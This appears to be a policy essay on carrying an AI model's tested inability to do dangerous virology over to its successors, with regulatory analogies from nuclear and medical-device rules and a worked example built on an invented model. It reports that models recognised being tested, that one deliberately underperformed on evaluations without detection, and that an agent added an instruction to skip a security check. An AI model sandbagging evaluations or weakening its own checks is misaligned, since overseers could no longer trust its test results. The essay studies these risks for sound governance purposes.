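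It is probably best to compare every successor with the original, keep a running total of relevant training data, and schedule full retests as a backstop. A successor that passes its full retest can become the new reference version, but *τ* has to stay unchanged, because otherwise the drift continues in larger steps.

### What an unchanged score can hide

A developer cannot conclude that the successor would be no help to specialists just because the reference version gave them no useful help and the successor scores no higher on a multiple-choice test. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two well-supported inferences can fail to support the conclusion people draw by combining them, because the studies behind them may concern different systems, tasks, conditions, outcomes or periods.

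Here the specialists measured practical help while the benchmark measured recall of facts, so the developer needs separate evidence that the two rise and fall together from one version to the next. A successor that is much better at planning, for example, could give more practical help with the same facts.

Reynolds uses an example from legal research software to show why even a designed inability needs testing. Vendors advertised that the design of their tools prevented invented answers, but a later study found invented material in more than 17% of responses.

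A model's average score can also stay the same while its individual answers change. In 145 of the comparisons Singh collected, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those it got a different set of questions right. A successor could forget ten facts about plant viruses and learn ten about viruses that spread between people without changing its total score. The developer should therefore report scores by topic and have a specialist read the questions that only the successor answered correctly.

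The score may also understate what the model can do. In its assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind acknowledged that testing environments may not bring out a model's full ability, and found that this model could recognise when it was being tested. OpenAI reports that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. If a successor is better than its predecessor at recognising tests, equal scores may hide a real increase in ability. Small filtered models are unlikely to recognise tests and underperform on them, but their larger successors might.

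The Code tries to guard against under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance by requiring developers to run the light-weight benchmarks under the same measure as their full evaluations. That measure calls for methods that limit both problems, such as fine-tuning.

Elicitation has to be equally strong for both versions. If testers have found better prompts since the original demonstration, they should try them on the reference version too. A gain that appears in both versions comes from the prompts, but it also means the reference version may never have qualified for inability credit.

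### Choosing tests that would reveal the ability

The developer can check whether a reduced test works by giving it to models that have some of the ability. The recovery experiments on the reference version already produce such models. If the developer saves a copy after each stage of fine-tuning, it has a series of models with more and more of the ability restored. Specialists can then identify the first copy that worries them. If the reduced test gives similar results for that copy and the reference version, it is too weak, however many questions it contains.

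The unfiltered twin helps the developer choose the questions. In the second format of *Deep Ignorance*, which had 868 questions, the twin must have correctly answered at least 103 that the strong-filter model got wrong. Such questions are more sensitive to a filter failure than questions both models get wrong. Some of the 103 will be lucky guesses, so the developer should keep only those where the difference recurs in other training runs. It should also hold some back for later successors.

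A short fine-tuning probe can also compare how much fine-tuning each version needs to recover the capability, if the developer runs it in stages of perhaps 1, 3, 10 and 30 million tokens and notes when the reference version and the successor each first reach *τ* on the held-back questions. If the reference version needs 30 million tokens and the successor needs 3 million, the change has removed most of the fine-tuning an attacker would have to do, even if the two models had identical scores before the probe.

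Computing is cheap for small models. At the rate estimated for *Deep Ignorance*, a 30-million-token run on a model of that size should cost around $5. Testing five learning rates three times each on two models would cost about $150. The same runs on models a hundred times as large would cost roughly $15,000, still much less than a panel of specialists.

A successor may recover removed knowledge faster than its predecessor simply because it learns faster. The developer can check by training both models on invented facts that neither has seen. If the successor learns these faster by about the same factor, the removed knowledge has probably not returned. But an attacker will still need less data than before, so the developer has to lower the recorded amount of data needed for recovery either way.

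When neither model reaches *τ* within 30 million tokens, the probe shows only that both need more than that to recover. It cannot show that the successor would withstand the 300 million tokens that testers used on the reference version. No published experiment seems to have measured how many tokens recovery takes across successive versions of a filtered model, so nobody knows how large a drop in that number should count as a warning. Until someone runs such an experiment, any drop clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs is a reason for a full retest.

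The probe measures how easily a model regains facts, but a successor may have improved mainly in planning or in solving practical problems. To check for this, a specialist can give both versions a few long tasks from the original demonstration and judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. A day or two of this work will not detect a small improvement, but it may detect one that matters in the laboratory even if the multiple-choice score is unchanged.

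## Who may decide that the credit carries over

When a successor passes a reduced test, someone still has to decide whether the test was adequate and whether the old evidence applies. The developer knows the model best but gains the most from a favourable decision. A regulator has no commercial stake in the decision, but it may never have seen the training data, and developers may ask it to decide every week.

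### Four ways to divide the decision

1. **The developer decides and keeps a record.** The regulator needs no knowledge of the model on the day of release. Its inspectors have to be able to reconstruct the reasoning later, and any mistake stays in use until they do.
2. **The developer decides and notifies the regulator.** The regulator needs staff who can read a technical report within days, and the power to act on what they find.
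3. **The developer acts within a plan that the regulator approved beforehand.** The regulator has to understand a whole class of changes, and the tests for them, before the developer makes any. After that it can work at the pace of an auditor.
4. **The developer waits for approval of each change.** The regulator has to judge every change about as fast as developers make them.

American nuclear operators already combine three of these. They keep records of the changes they screen out, send the NRC summaries of the changes they evaluate, and wait for a licence amendment before making any change that meets one of the eight criteria.

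The choice has a large effect on how many reviewers a regulator needs, which is roughly

reviewers = (changes per year × days per review) ÷ working days per year.

Suppose ten developers each make 100 successors a year that rely on older evidence, and reviewing or auditing one successor takes a regulator 20 working days. At 220 working days a year, the regulator would need about 91 people to approve every successor. If it instead spent 100 days on a plan for each developer and then audited one successor in twenty, it would need about nine people. These inputs are invented, but the staffing totals are on the scale of real agencies. The experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and they wanted the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office to grow to 100 staff for all of its work.

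### What AI laws and bills require for a modified model

The EU's Code mostly follows the second arrangement. Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to update its report on a model when something materially undermines its reasons for finding the risk acceptable. Examples include further training after release, access to new tools and more computing power when the model runs. If the developer makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before it puts the changed model on the market. It may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

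The developer sends the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, which means signing it off internally. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and take up to 15 business days to provide the full one. The developer does not need the Office's approval for the change. The AI Act separately gives the Commission power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though this does little about weights people have already downloaded.

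The developer also decides whether a change is material. If it concludes that a round of fine-tuning was not material, it sends no update. It must still keep track of its key risk decisions in case the Office asks, so for these changes the Code works like the first arrangement.

Two of the Code's reporting duties suit inability credit well. First, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. This list is also the last entry in the record for a reference version. Second, the developer must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. Together, these duties provide much of a change plan, but nobody approves it.

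Size limits may leave out many of the models for which designed inability matters most. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²², less than a four-hundredth of that. Customers who modify a model can fall even further below the limit that applies to them. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model trained with 550 billion, or about 0.06%. A customer could therefore train on the removed subject several hundred times as long as the attack did before reaching the threshold.

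California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part.

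This lets the developer choose the criterion but requires it to commit to one publicly. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting training into stages. New York and Illinois have followed with their own frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

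Congress is considering stronger arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

The fourth arrangement is to require approval before a company releases an advanced model, as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would. Its effect on successors would depend on what counts as a model. If every new set of weights counts, the regulator faces the staffing problem described above. If only newly pretrained models count, a developer could use fine-tuning to restore an ability that filtering had removed, without needing approval.

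The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. These evaluators could learn of a modification while the developer is still planning it, which would inform the regulator better than any report could. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs. A limit on inputs could be close to what inability credit needs, since the number of training tokens on a removed subject is an input. But most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

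Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organisations to verify models. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, called for independent audits and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). For inability credit, continuing assessments have an advantage over a single check at release because they can cover changes the developer makes afterwards.

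### What companies gained and lost by dropping numbers

Most decisions about successors still follow the companies' own policies. The three leading American developers have all replaced numerical triggers for new tests with qualitative ones. The older triggers used "effective compute", which measures a model's improvement by the increase in training computation that would have produced it.

| Company | Earlier trigger for new tests | Later wording |
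|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation (2025) | A model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks the company has publicly analysed (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute during training (2023) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards reports do not cover, including updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains (2025) |
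| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (2025) |

OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). OpenAI's wording is the most useful for inability credit because it explicitly includes distilled models and covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or releasing the weights.

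Anthropic's history shows most clearly why the numerical limits were dropped. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model had to go through comprehensive tests if it reached either of two limits relative to the last model tested that way. One limit was an increase in effective compute, and the other was six months of fine-tuning and better prompting. Below both limits, "no further testing is necessary", although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order it anyway. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much the fine-tuning and prompting had added. It also described effective compute as an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

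An earlier version of the policy set the interval at three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to do frequent evaluations rather than thorough ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required, because its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Dropping the three-month and sixfold figures gave the testers more time and removed a precision that the science did not support.

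The drawback is that outsiders have less to check. Anthropic could admit to being three days late because the policy contained a date. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a company noticed too late that a model was "significantly more capable". The older numbers also carried more serious consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

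The baseline has also changed. Under version 2.2, only a comprehensive assessment set a new baseline for later models. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card is enough. A modest successor with a short analysis can therefore become the baseline for the next model, which makes it easier for small increases to add up unnoticed. As a backstop, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, whether or not any of them set off the trigger.

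Anthropic can cover similar models with one analysis in these reports if it justifies grouping them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the policy. Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the company has withheld information from the report that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request a review in other cases.

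Anthropic carries evidence across versions on other subjects too. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. Outside readers have to judge how similar the old and new models are largely from what the company chooses to publish.

The old numbers would not have protected a filtered model very well anyway. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of subjects such as coding and science. If someone completely undid Rathi and Radford's token filter, effective compute on medical text alone would rise about 7,000-fold, while the average over a broad mix might hardly change. A fourfold limit on that average could have missed the change, though the same limit on medical text would have caught it early.

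Designed inability makes some numeric limits practical again. Companies dropped theirs because nobody could measure general capability precisely enough, but a developer can count the tokens on a removed subject, record the filter version and name the teacher model. A policy could keep the phrase "significantly more capable" for general improvement and set a fixed limit on each of these. An auditor could check those limits without having to agree with the developer about what the model can do.

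### Approving a plan instead of each change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes in advance for medical devices that contain machine learning, such as software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. A manufacturer may want to retrain that software every few months, while the FDA aims to decide on a routine clearance within 90 days of its own review time. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the full evaluation of its predecessor by about a month, so a regulator working at the FDA's pace would have had two or three versions waiting at once.

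In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In its final guidance for AI software, from December 2024, the agency recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol setting out what data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the result must pass and how it will release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect one another.

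Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the protocol. If a retrained version fails the tests, the plan does not cover its release. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission for a significant change.

The 2022 law also deals with gradual drift. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. When the older device has a change plan, the law permits comparison only with the version the FDA cleared, not with versions the manufacturer changed under the plan. Comparing every successor model with the original reference version guards against drift in the same way.

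For a filtered language model, a plan could permit fine-tuning on data that has passed the recorded filter, up to a stated number of tokens on the removed subject. It would name the allowed forms of compression and exclude new search tools and teacher models trained on unfiltered data. The protocol would set the reduced test, its margin and the fine-tuning probe in advance, and require fresh questions for each successor. The regulator would examine the reference version's record closely once, then audit a sample of the decisions to carry the credit over.

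The comparison with medical devices has limits. A manufacturer can test stroke software on scans whose diagnosis doctors know, and patients do not try to defeat the software. A developer claiming an inability has to show that the model lacks a capability, and people will keep inventing new ways to elicit it. An AI plan should therefore expire after a set time or number of successors, and lapse immediately if someone finds an attack that costs much less than the recorded recovery cost.

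The NRC proposed similar changes in July 2026. It would allow quantitative risk results in decisions about plant changes, and it would approve an operator's programme for validating evaluation methods instead of approving each method separately. The second idea is more useful for AI because benchmarks leak into training data and attacks improve, so a developer may need to replace its reduced test before a regulator could review the new one.

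This could reopen the loophole of relaxing a method and then using the relaxed method to pass a change. If the agency approves only the programme, protection against this depends on how strict the programme is. An AI developer could likewise replace a test that a successor fails with one that the successor passes. A good programme would therefore require every new test to detect partly recovered copies of the reference version at least as well as the old test did.

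Quantitative risk results are harder to transfer. Nuclear operators have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often fine-tuning restores a filtered ability. A single risk figure could also let a developer offset a greater danger in one subject with a smaller one in another, which operators cannot do under the eight criteria.

A rule the NRC issued in October 2026 resembles inability credit more closely. It lets reactor licence applicants reuse evidence from reactors the government has demonstrated, provided they identify how their own reactors differ. The idea comes from a presidential order of May 2025, which told the NRC to create a faster route for designs the Defense or Energy Department had already tested and to concentrate on risks those departments had not addressed.

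An AI rule of this kind would make the developer list every difference between the successor and the reference version. It is sensible to ask this of the developer, which knows what it changed, and most of the differences, such as new data, a new filter, other starting weights or a different teacher, would be easy to check. But the developer can list only the differences it has recognised. Edison listed the new features of its San Onofre steam generators as improvements, and a developer might likewise report a better reasoning procedure as an improvement without realising that the model can now work out some of what the filter removed. The list is therefore useful for choosing which tests to run, but it cannot replace them.

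### Whether developers can be trusted to decide

Nuclear regulation provides good evidence for leaving many decisions with the developer, because the strict reading of the old rule discouraged operators from making some beneficial changes. Similarly, an AI developer that needs permission to retrain a model with a better filter may keep using the worse one. Outside review also takes time from the few biosecurity specialists who carry out the original tests.

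Anthropic's three-month interval has little bearing on who should decide. The rigid requirement made the tests worse, but the company had set it for itself, so the episode is evidence only against testing too often. The argument from cost is also weaker for small filtered models than for large ones. The fine-tuning probe described earlier would cost about $150 in computing for a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. A regulator with the weights and the held-back questions could repeat it for every successor and still spend less than on one day of a specialist panel.

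What developers have published supports the case for outside review. Google DeepMind reported no material increase in risk for its Gemini models but gave no scores, so outsiders could not check its findings. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage, so that its case did not depend on those assessments alone. A policy that leaves the judgement to the company would have allowed a less careful developer to resolve the same doubt in its own favour.

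Some developers accept this. Anthropic's current policy recommends that third parties eventually determine which developers have to make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already begun working with such evaluators and can afford them more easily than a small competitor, so the proposal is partly self-interested. Still, Anthropic is asking for a check even though it has much to gain from deciding alone. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

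The strongest objection to outside review is that outsiders also miss things, and their approval can do harm if it leads everyone to stop looking. The NRC's inspectors missed things at San Onofre, but they checked the paperwork and not the calculations behind it. A reviewer of an AI model should run an independent test on the successor, because a developer that has overlooked something will have left it out of the paperwork too.

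Embedded evaluators are probably the best available way to keep up with frequent model changes, because they can follow many small ones without waiting for a report on each. They would need the authority to hold back a release, since otherwise they could only advise the developer. They would also do little for open-weight models that customers modify after downloading, because there is no single company to embed them in.

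A developer should have more freedom to decide alone when a mistake can be undone. If it fine-tunes a filtered model on unrelated, screened data and keeps the result on its own servers, it can reasonably make the decision itself and keep a record, because it can withdraw the model. If it intends to publish the weights, an outside party should approve at least the plan beforehand, because nobody can recall published weights. In either case, the developer should need prior approval to change the reduced test outside an approved validation programme, to raise the score at which testers still treat the ability as absent, or to replace the reference version with a more capable one. These decisions affect how every later version is judged, so a developer that controlled them could pass almost any model without breaking its own rules.

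## Worked example: one filtered model and six successors

A developer could turn the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 into questions about a designed inability. The questions below are an illustration that no regulator or company uses, and better experiments could change every threshold in the example.

In this translation, an accident means that someone gets help with the dangerous task. The data filter corresponds to safety equipment, and a malfunction is a relevant document that the filter misses. The barrier is the amount of training needed to restore the ability.

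| Nuclear criterion | Question about the successor |
|---|---|
| Accident more frequent | Could more of the removed knowledge enter the weights by any route, such as new documents, a teacher's outputs, pages retrieved during reinforcement learning or another model's weights? |
| Malfunction more likely | Has anything weakened the filter, such as a looser threshold, new vocabulary or another language? |
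| Accident more harmful | Is the successor clearly better at reasoning or planning, so that a failure would do more harm? |
| Malfunction more harmful | Would the successor learn more from each document that the filter misses? |
| Different type of accident | Does the change make a new kind of misuse possible? |
| Malfunction with a different result | Could new tools or longer inputs supply the removed knowledge while the model is running? |
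| Barrier limit exceeded or altered | Has training on the removed subject used more than a set fraction of the recovery cost, or does the developer want to change that fraction or the danger level *τ*? |
| Method of evaluation changed | Has the developer changed the tests, the scoring or the elicitation? |

If every answer is no, the developer runs a reduced test, writes down its reasons and goes ahead. If any "no" depends on an estimate, the developer also notifies an outside reviewer, which could be a regulator or an independent organisation. If any answer is yes, the developer needs the reviewer's approval before it relies on the credit. As at a reactor, a good answer to one question cannot offset a bad answer to another.

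The training limit counts only text about the removed subject, starting from the reference version. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that a limit on fine-tuning in general would work badly because a small amount of fine-tuning can still raise the risk, and a company can stop just short of the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a related trick, in which a developer fine-tunes an existing model with less computation than the legal limit, even though the original training and the fine-tuning together exceed it. A developer could still stop just short of the limit used here, so it has to be far below the amount of text that restores the ability.

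### Published proposals for sorting changes

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes written questions about AI systems that government agencies use. After a "material model change", an agency would have to give notice, update its file on the system and explain the expected effects. The questions include whether the update changes the factors that drive the system's outputs, and whether it changes the basic structure or only the parameters. A short fine-tune on virology papers changes only the parameters, so asking about structure would not detect it.

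For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for an impact analysis of changes such as fine-tuning, new tools and modified cloud services. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour or exposure to hazards may need a new evaluation of the whole system. A developer applying this to a filtered model would still have to decide which changes count as minor.

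*Update Opacity* (2026) focuses more on data. It covers the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require a provider to show that its system meets the Act's requirements. New data sources, relabelling, new cleaning pipelines and altered validation protocols can each require a new assessment. These changes overlap with the questions above on new knowledge, the filter and the tests.

The Act's own test is whether a change is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and affects either compliance or the system's intended purpose. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), such a change legally creates a new system, which needs a new assessment.

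Reynolds argues that an update should reopen only those links in an argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions and scoring procedures can often stay in use, while claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially. The decisions below follow this approach, so a "yes" can leave part of the inability credit intact.

### The reference version

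Alder is an invented language model whose figures are loosely based on *Deep Ignorance*. Its developer filtered virology out of the training data and sells access through its own servers. Customers can also order fine-tuned versions, which stay on those servers.

| Entry | Alder |
|---|---|
| Size and training data | 7 billion parameters; 600 billion tokens of English text |
| Filter | Removes any document with two or more of 6,000 listed terms; misses about 2% of relevant documents |
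| Score on 2,000 virology questions | 25%, the same as guessing (unfiltered twin: 37%) |
| Danger level *τ* | 30%, the score of the first partly restored copy that worried specialists |
| Recovery cost | 100 million tokens of virology papers to reach 30%; about $18 of computing |
| Limit for successors | One tenth of that, or 10 million tokens in total |
| Tools and access | No search; the developer runs the filter on every prompt; the weights are private |

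The record expires after six months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model was unable to scheme (work secretly against its developer). It recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case stays valid and why, and that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For Alder, that behaviour could be a score above 30% with any prompt, or an attack that succeeds with far fewer than 100 million tokens.

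### Compressed weights and customer-service text

The developer first rounds Alder's weights from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the file from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Rounding adds no new knowledge to the weights, doesn't affect the filter, and doesn't improve the model's reasoning, so every answer is no. The developer still has to give both versions the 2,000 questions, because there seems to be no published test of compression on a model with filtered pretraining data. If the rounded copy passes, the developer can carry the credit over on its own authority and keep a record. If Alder had relied on unlearning instead of filtering, the developer would have to run a full retest, because rounding can reverse unlearning.

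Next, a telephone company orders a version trained on 40,000 customer-service conversations, about 20 million tokens. The filter flags 60 conversations, and a specialist who reads them finds that the customers were complaining about computer viruses. Even if all 60 had been about virology, they would have added only 30,000 tokens to a running total that may reach 10 million. Every answer is again no, and the developer decides alone after the filter search and the 2,000 questions. The best support for this decision is that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not change after long training on Wikipedia text.

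If the two versions disagree on 12% of the questions and the permitted increase is two points, a harmless successor will fail this test about one time in six. The developer can plan for this by allowing one repeat with new questions, which cuts that failure rate to about 3%. But the repeat also increases the chance that a successor that has gained two points will pass, from 5% to nearly 10%.

The telephone company may want the same fine-tuning every month with newer conversations. For such cases, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes "recipe cards" that would state in advance how often a run of a given training recipe misses its acceptance criteria. The developer could then tell whether a failed test in March was bad luck or a sign that something had changed.

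### New web text and a larger model

The developer then continues Alder's pretraining on 60 billion tokens from a new crawl of the web, using the old filter. Specialists read a sample of the documents that got through and estimate that the filter now misses 4% of relevant text, because the list lacks recent terms. If 1% of the crawl is about virology, about

60 billion × 0.01 × 0.04 = 24 million

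relevant tokens get through. The filter has become weaker and the training would exceed the limit, so the developer cannot go ahead on the old evidence.

The developer can add the missing terms and filter the crawl again before training. If a new sample gives a miss rate of 1%, the leak falls to 6 million tokens, which is within the limit. General test scores rise by only one point, so the remaining answers are also no. The developer must then complete the 2,000 questions, a fine-tuning probe and a day of blind comparison by a specialist. It can make the decision itself, but it notifies the reviewer because the miss rate is an estimate. Any later version trained from this one can take in only 4 million more leaked tokens before reaching the limit.

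The limit is probably stricter than necessary for text scattered through a crawl. By the same arithmetic, the filter for Alder's original pretraining let through about 120 million relevant tokens, more than the attack needed, and Alder still scores no better than guessing. The developer could use small models to measure how much less models learn from scattered text, and ask the reviewer for a higher limit.

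The developer trains its next model from new random weights with four times the computation, using 14 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. The filter is as accurate as before, but it now lets through about 240 million relevant tokens. The new model also reasons better and may learn more from each relevant document the filter misses, so the developer has to answer yes to three questions.

There is some reason to expect a good result. If the filter holds the new model back as much as Rathi and Radford's document filter did, the model would predict text on the removed subject like an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of its computation, which is about two-fifteenths of Alder's. It would then be well behind Alder's unfiltered twin, but nobody can say whether it would score below 30%.

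When Anthropic could not establish its sixfold safety buffer, it relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A fourfold increase is smaller than that buffer, but extrapolating across it is still not equivalent to testing the new model.

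The evidence that the filter works therefore carries over to Alder's successor, but the scores and the recovery cost do not. The developer must check the filter on a pair of small models, then fully retest the finished model. Training a full-size unfiltered twin would add about $420,000 in computing at $5 per chip-hour, so the developer would probably use the small pair instead. The reviewer has to approve the result, because the new model would replace Alder as the reference version.

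### A student of an unfiltered teacher

The developer also wants a cheap model with 3 billion parameters. The developer trains it from new random weights on 30 billion tokens of answers and reasoning written by a much stronger teacher model, whose own training data was not filtered for virology. The developer runs Alder's filter on everything the teacher writes.

This does not keep the removed knowledge out, because the teacher's output can convey it without the listed terms, and the developer has measured the filter's accuracy only on web documents. The student may also learn to reason better. The developer has to answer yes to the questions on new knowledge, the filter and general ability, and it cannot count the virology tokens the student has seen.

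None of Alder's credit carries over to the student, even though the student is less than half Alder's size. The developer must fully retest the student, and the reviewer decides whether the developer may rely on the result. If the student passes, it has only a tested inability, so the next change to it would be much harder to judge than a change to Alder.

A better plan would be to wait for the 14-billion-parameter model. If that model passes its own retest, it can write the student's training text, and the developer can again argue that the student had no source for the missing facts.

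### Unchanged weights with web search

Finally, the developer connects Alder to a search engine. The weights don't change, so the 25% score is still correct for Alder without search. But a search tool can supply the removed papers, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used such text well. A user could also ask Alder to collect and combine dozens of papers, a kind of misuse nobody tested. The answers to the questions about run-time knowledge and new misuse are both yes.

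Applying change criteria to an unchanged model is similar to what nuclear operators have to do. The rule's text in the eCFR covers tests and experiments as well as changes, including any use of existing equipment outside the bounds of the plant's design. An operator may therefore need approval even if it replaces no equipment.

European rules differ on this point. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that retrieving documents, or choosing tools from a documented list, is not a substantial modification of a high-risk system, because the weights and architecture stay the same. The EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, counts new tools as a material change. It also treats copies of a model with different tools as different versions, and requires developers to test a model with the tools they expect it to have. Alder is far too small for the Code to apply,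 but the Code's approach suits inability credit better, because dangerous help is just as dangerous whether the knowledge came from the weights or from a web page.

Changes outside the weights can also last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on AI agents that revise their own instructions. Contaminated test tasks led one agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on clean tasks. If Alder could save notes from its searches, virology information might build up in them and remain after the developer switched off the search tool.

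Alder's credit lapses for this product, though it still holds for the version without search. To argue that the product is safe, the developer has to repeat the specialists' tasks with search on and compare the results with what people achieve using the same search engine alone. The developer could instead run the filter on every page before Alder reads it, but it would then be relying on a safeguard, which it would have to test. Either way, the reviewer has to approve the new argument before launch.

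The same property can be useful to a company that controls access. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users.

### How publishing the weights changes the decisions

The table summarises the six cases. Its last column shows what happens if the developer offers the same model as a download.

| Successor | Questions answered yes | Tests owed | Decision with private weights | Decision with published weights |
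|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | None | 2,000 questions | Developer carries the credit over | Reviewer must approve |
| Customer-service version | None | Filter search; 2,000 questions | Developer carries the credit over | Reviewer must approve |
| New crawl, repaired filter | None | Document sample; 2,000 questions; fine-tuning probe; specialist comparison | Developer carries the credit over and notifies the reviewer | Reviewer must approve; new recovery cost needed |
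| Four times the computation | Three: general ability, harm from missed documents, new knowledge | Filter check; full retest | Reviewer decides; only the evidence about the filter carries over | Same |
| Student of an unfiltered teacher | Three: new knowledge, filter, general ability | Full retest | Reviewer decides; no credit carries over | Same |
| Web search added | Two: run-time knowledge, new misuse | Specialists' tasks with search on | Credit lapses; reviewer decides on a new argument | Credit shrinks for every version, with or without search |

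Because publication is irreversible, the reviewer makes three decisions that the developer would otherwise make. If Alder is already public, anyone can compress its weights, so requiring approval for the compressed copy achieves little. A sensible reviewer would therefore test the common compressed formats before approving the first release.

Publication also removes the prompt filter and lets anyone add a search tool to any version, so the web search case no longer applies only to a special product. The developer can then claim only that the model does not know virology from memory.

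The 10-million-token limit also loses its purpose, because the developer cannot control how much training others do. The reviewer has to ask whether the resources needed for full recovery are a serious obstacle. For Alder, full recovery takes $18 of computing and about 16,000 papers. Maiwald and colleagues found similarly low computing costs for protein models. When recovery takes so little, a reviewer could reasonably give the inability little weight in any published version. The version trained on the new crawl needs its own measurement, because its 6 million extra tokens may have given an attacker a head start.

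### Where the comparison with reactors fails

An engineer can usually say what a pump is for and which other equipment depends on it, but nobody can do this for most of a model's weights. Lee and colleagues warn that safety arguments based on understanding each component therefore cannot fully apply to large neural networks. The best reply is to trace the training data instead. The developer does not know which weights would hold virology, but it can show which documents shaped the weights and which filter those documents passed. This works better for facts than for skills, because a model can build skills from permitted text. Confining a subject to removable weights would give a model something closer to a part with a known function, but researchers have tried this only on fairly small models.

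AI developers also lack the failure records that nuclear operators have, so for now they must rely on quantities such as tokens and recovery cost. But they can start collecting failure rates. If a developer tests 300 similar fine-tuned versions and none has regained the ability, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1% (3/300), provided the tests would have detected a failure. This bound would not apply to other kinds of change, such as replacing the model. Sun and colleagues cite an AI agent for statistical analysis whose false positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78% when its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5.

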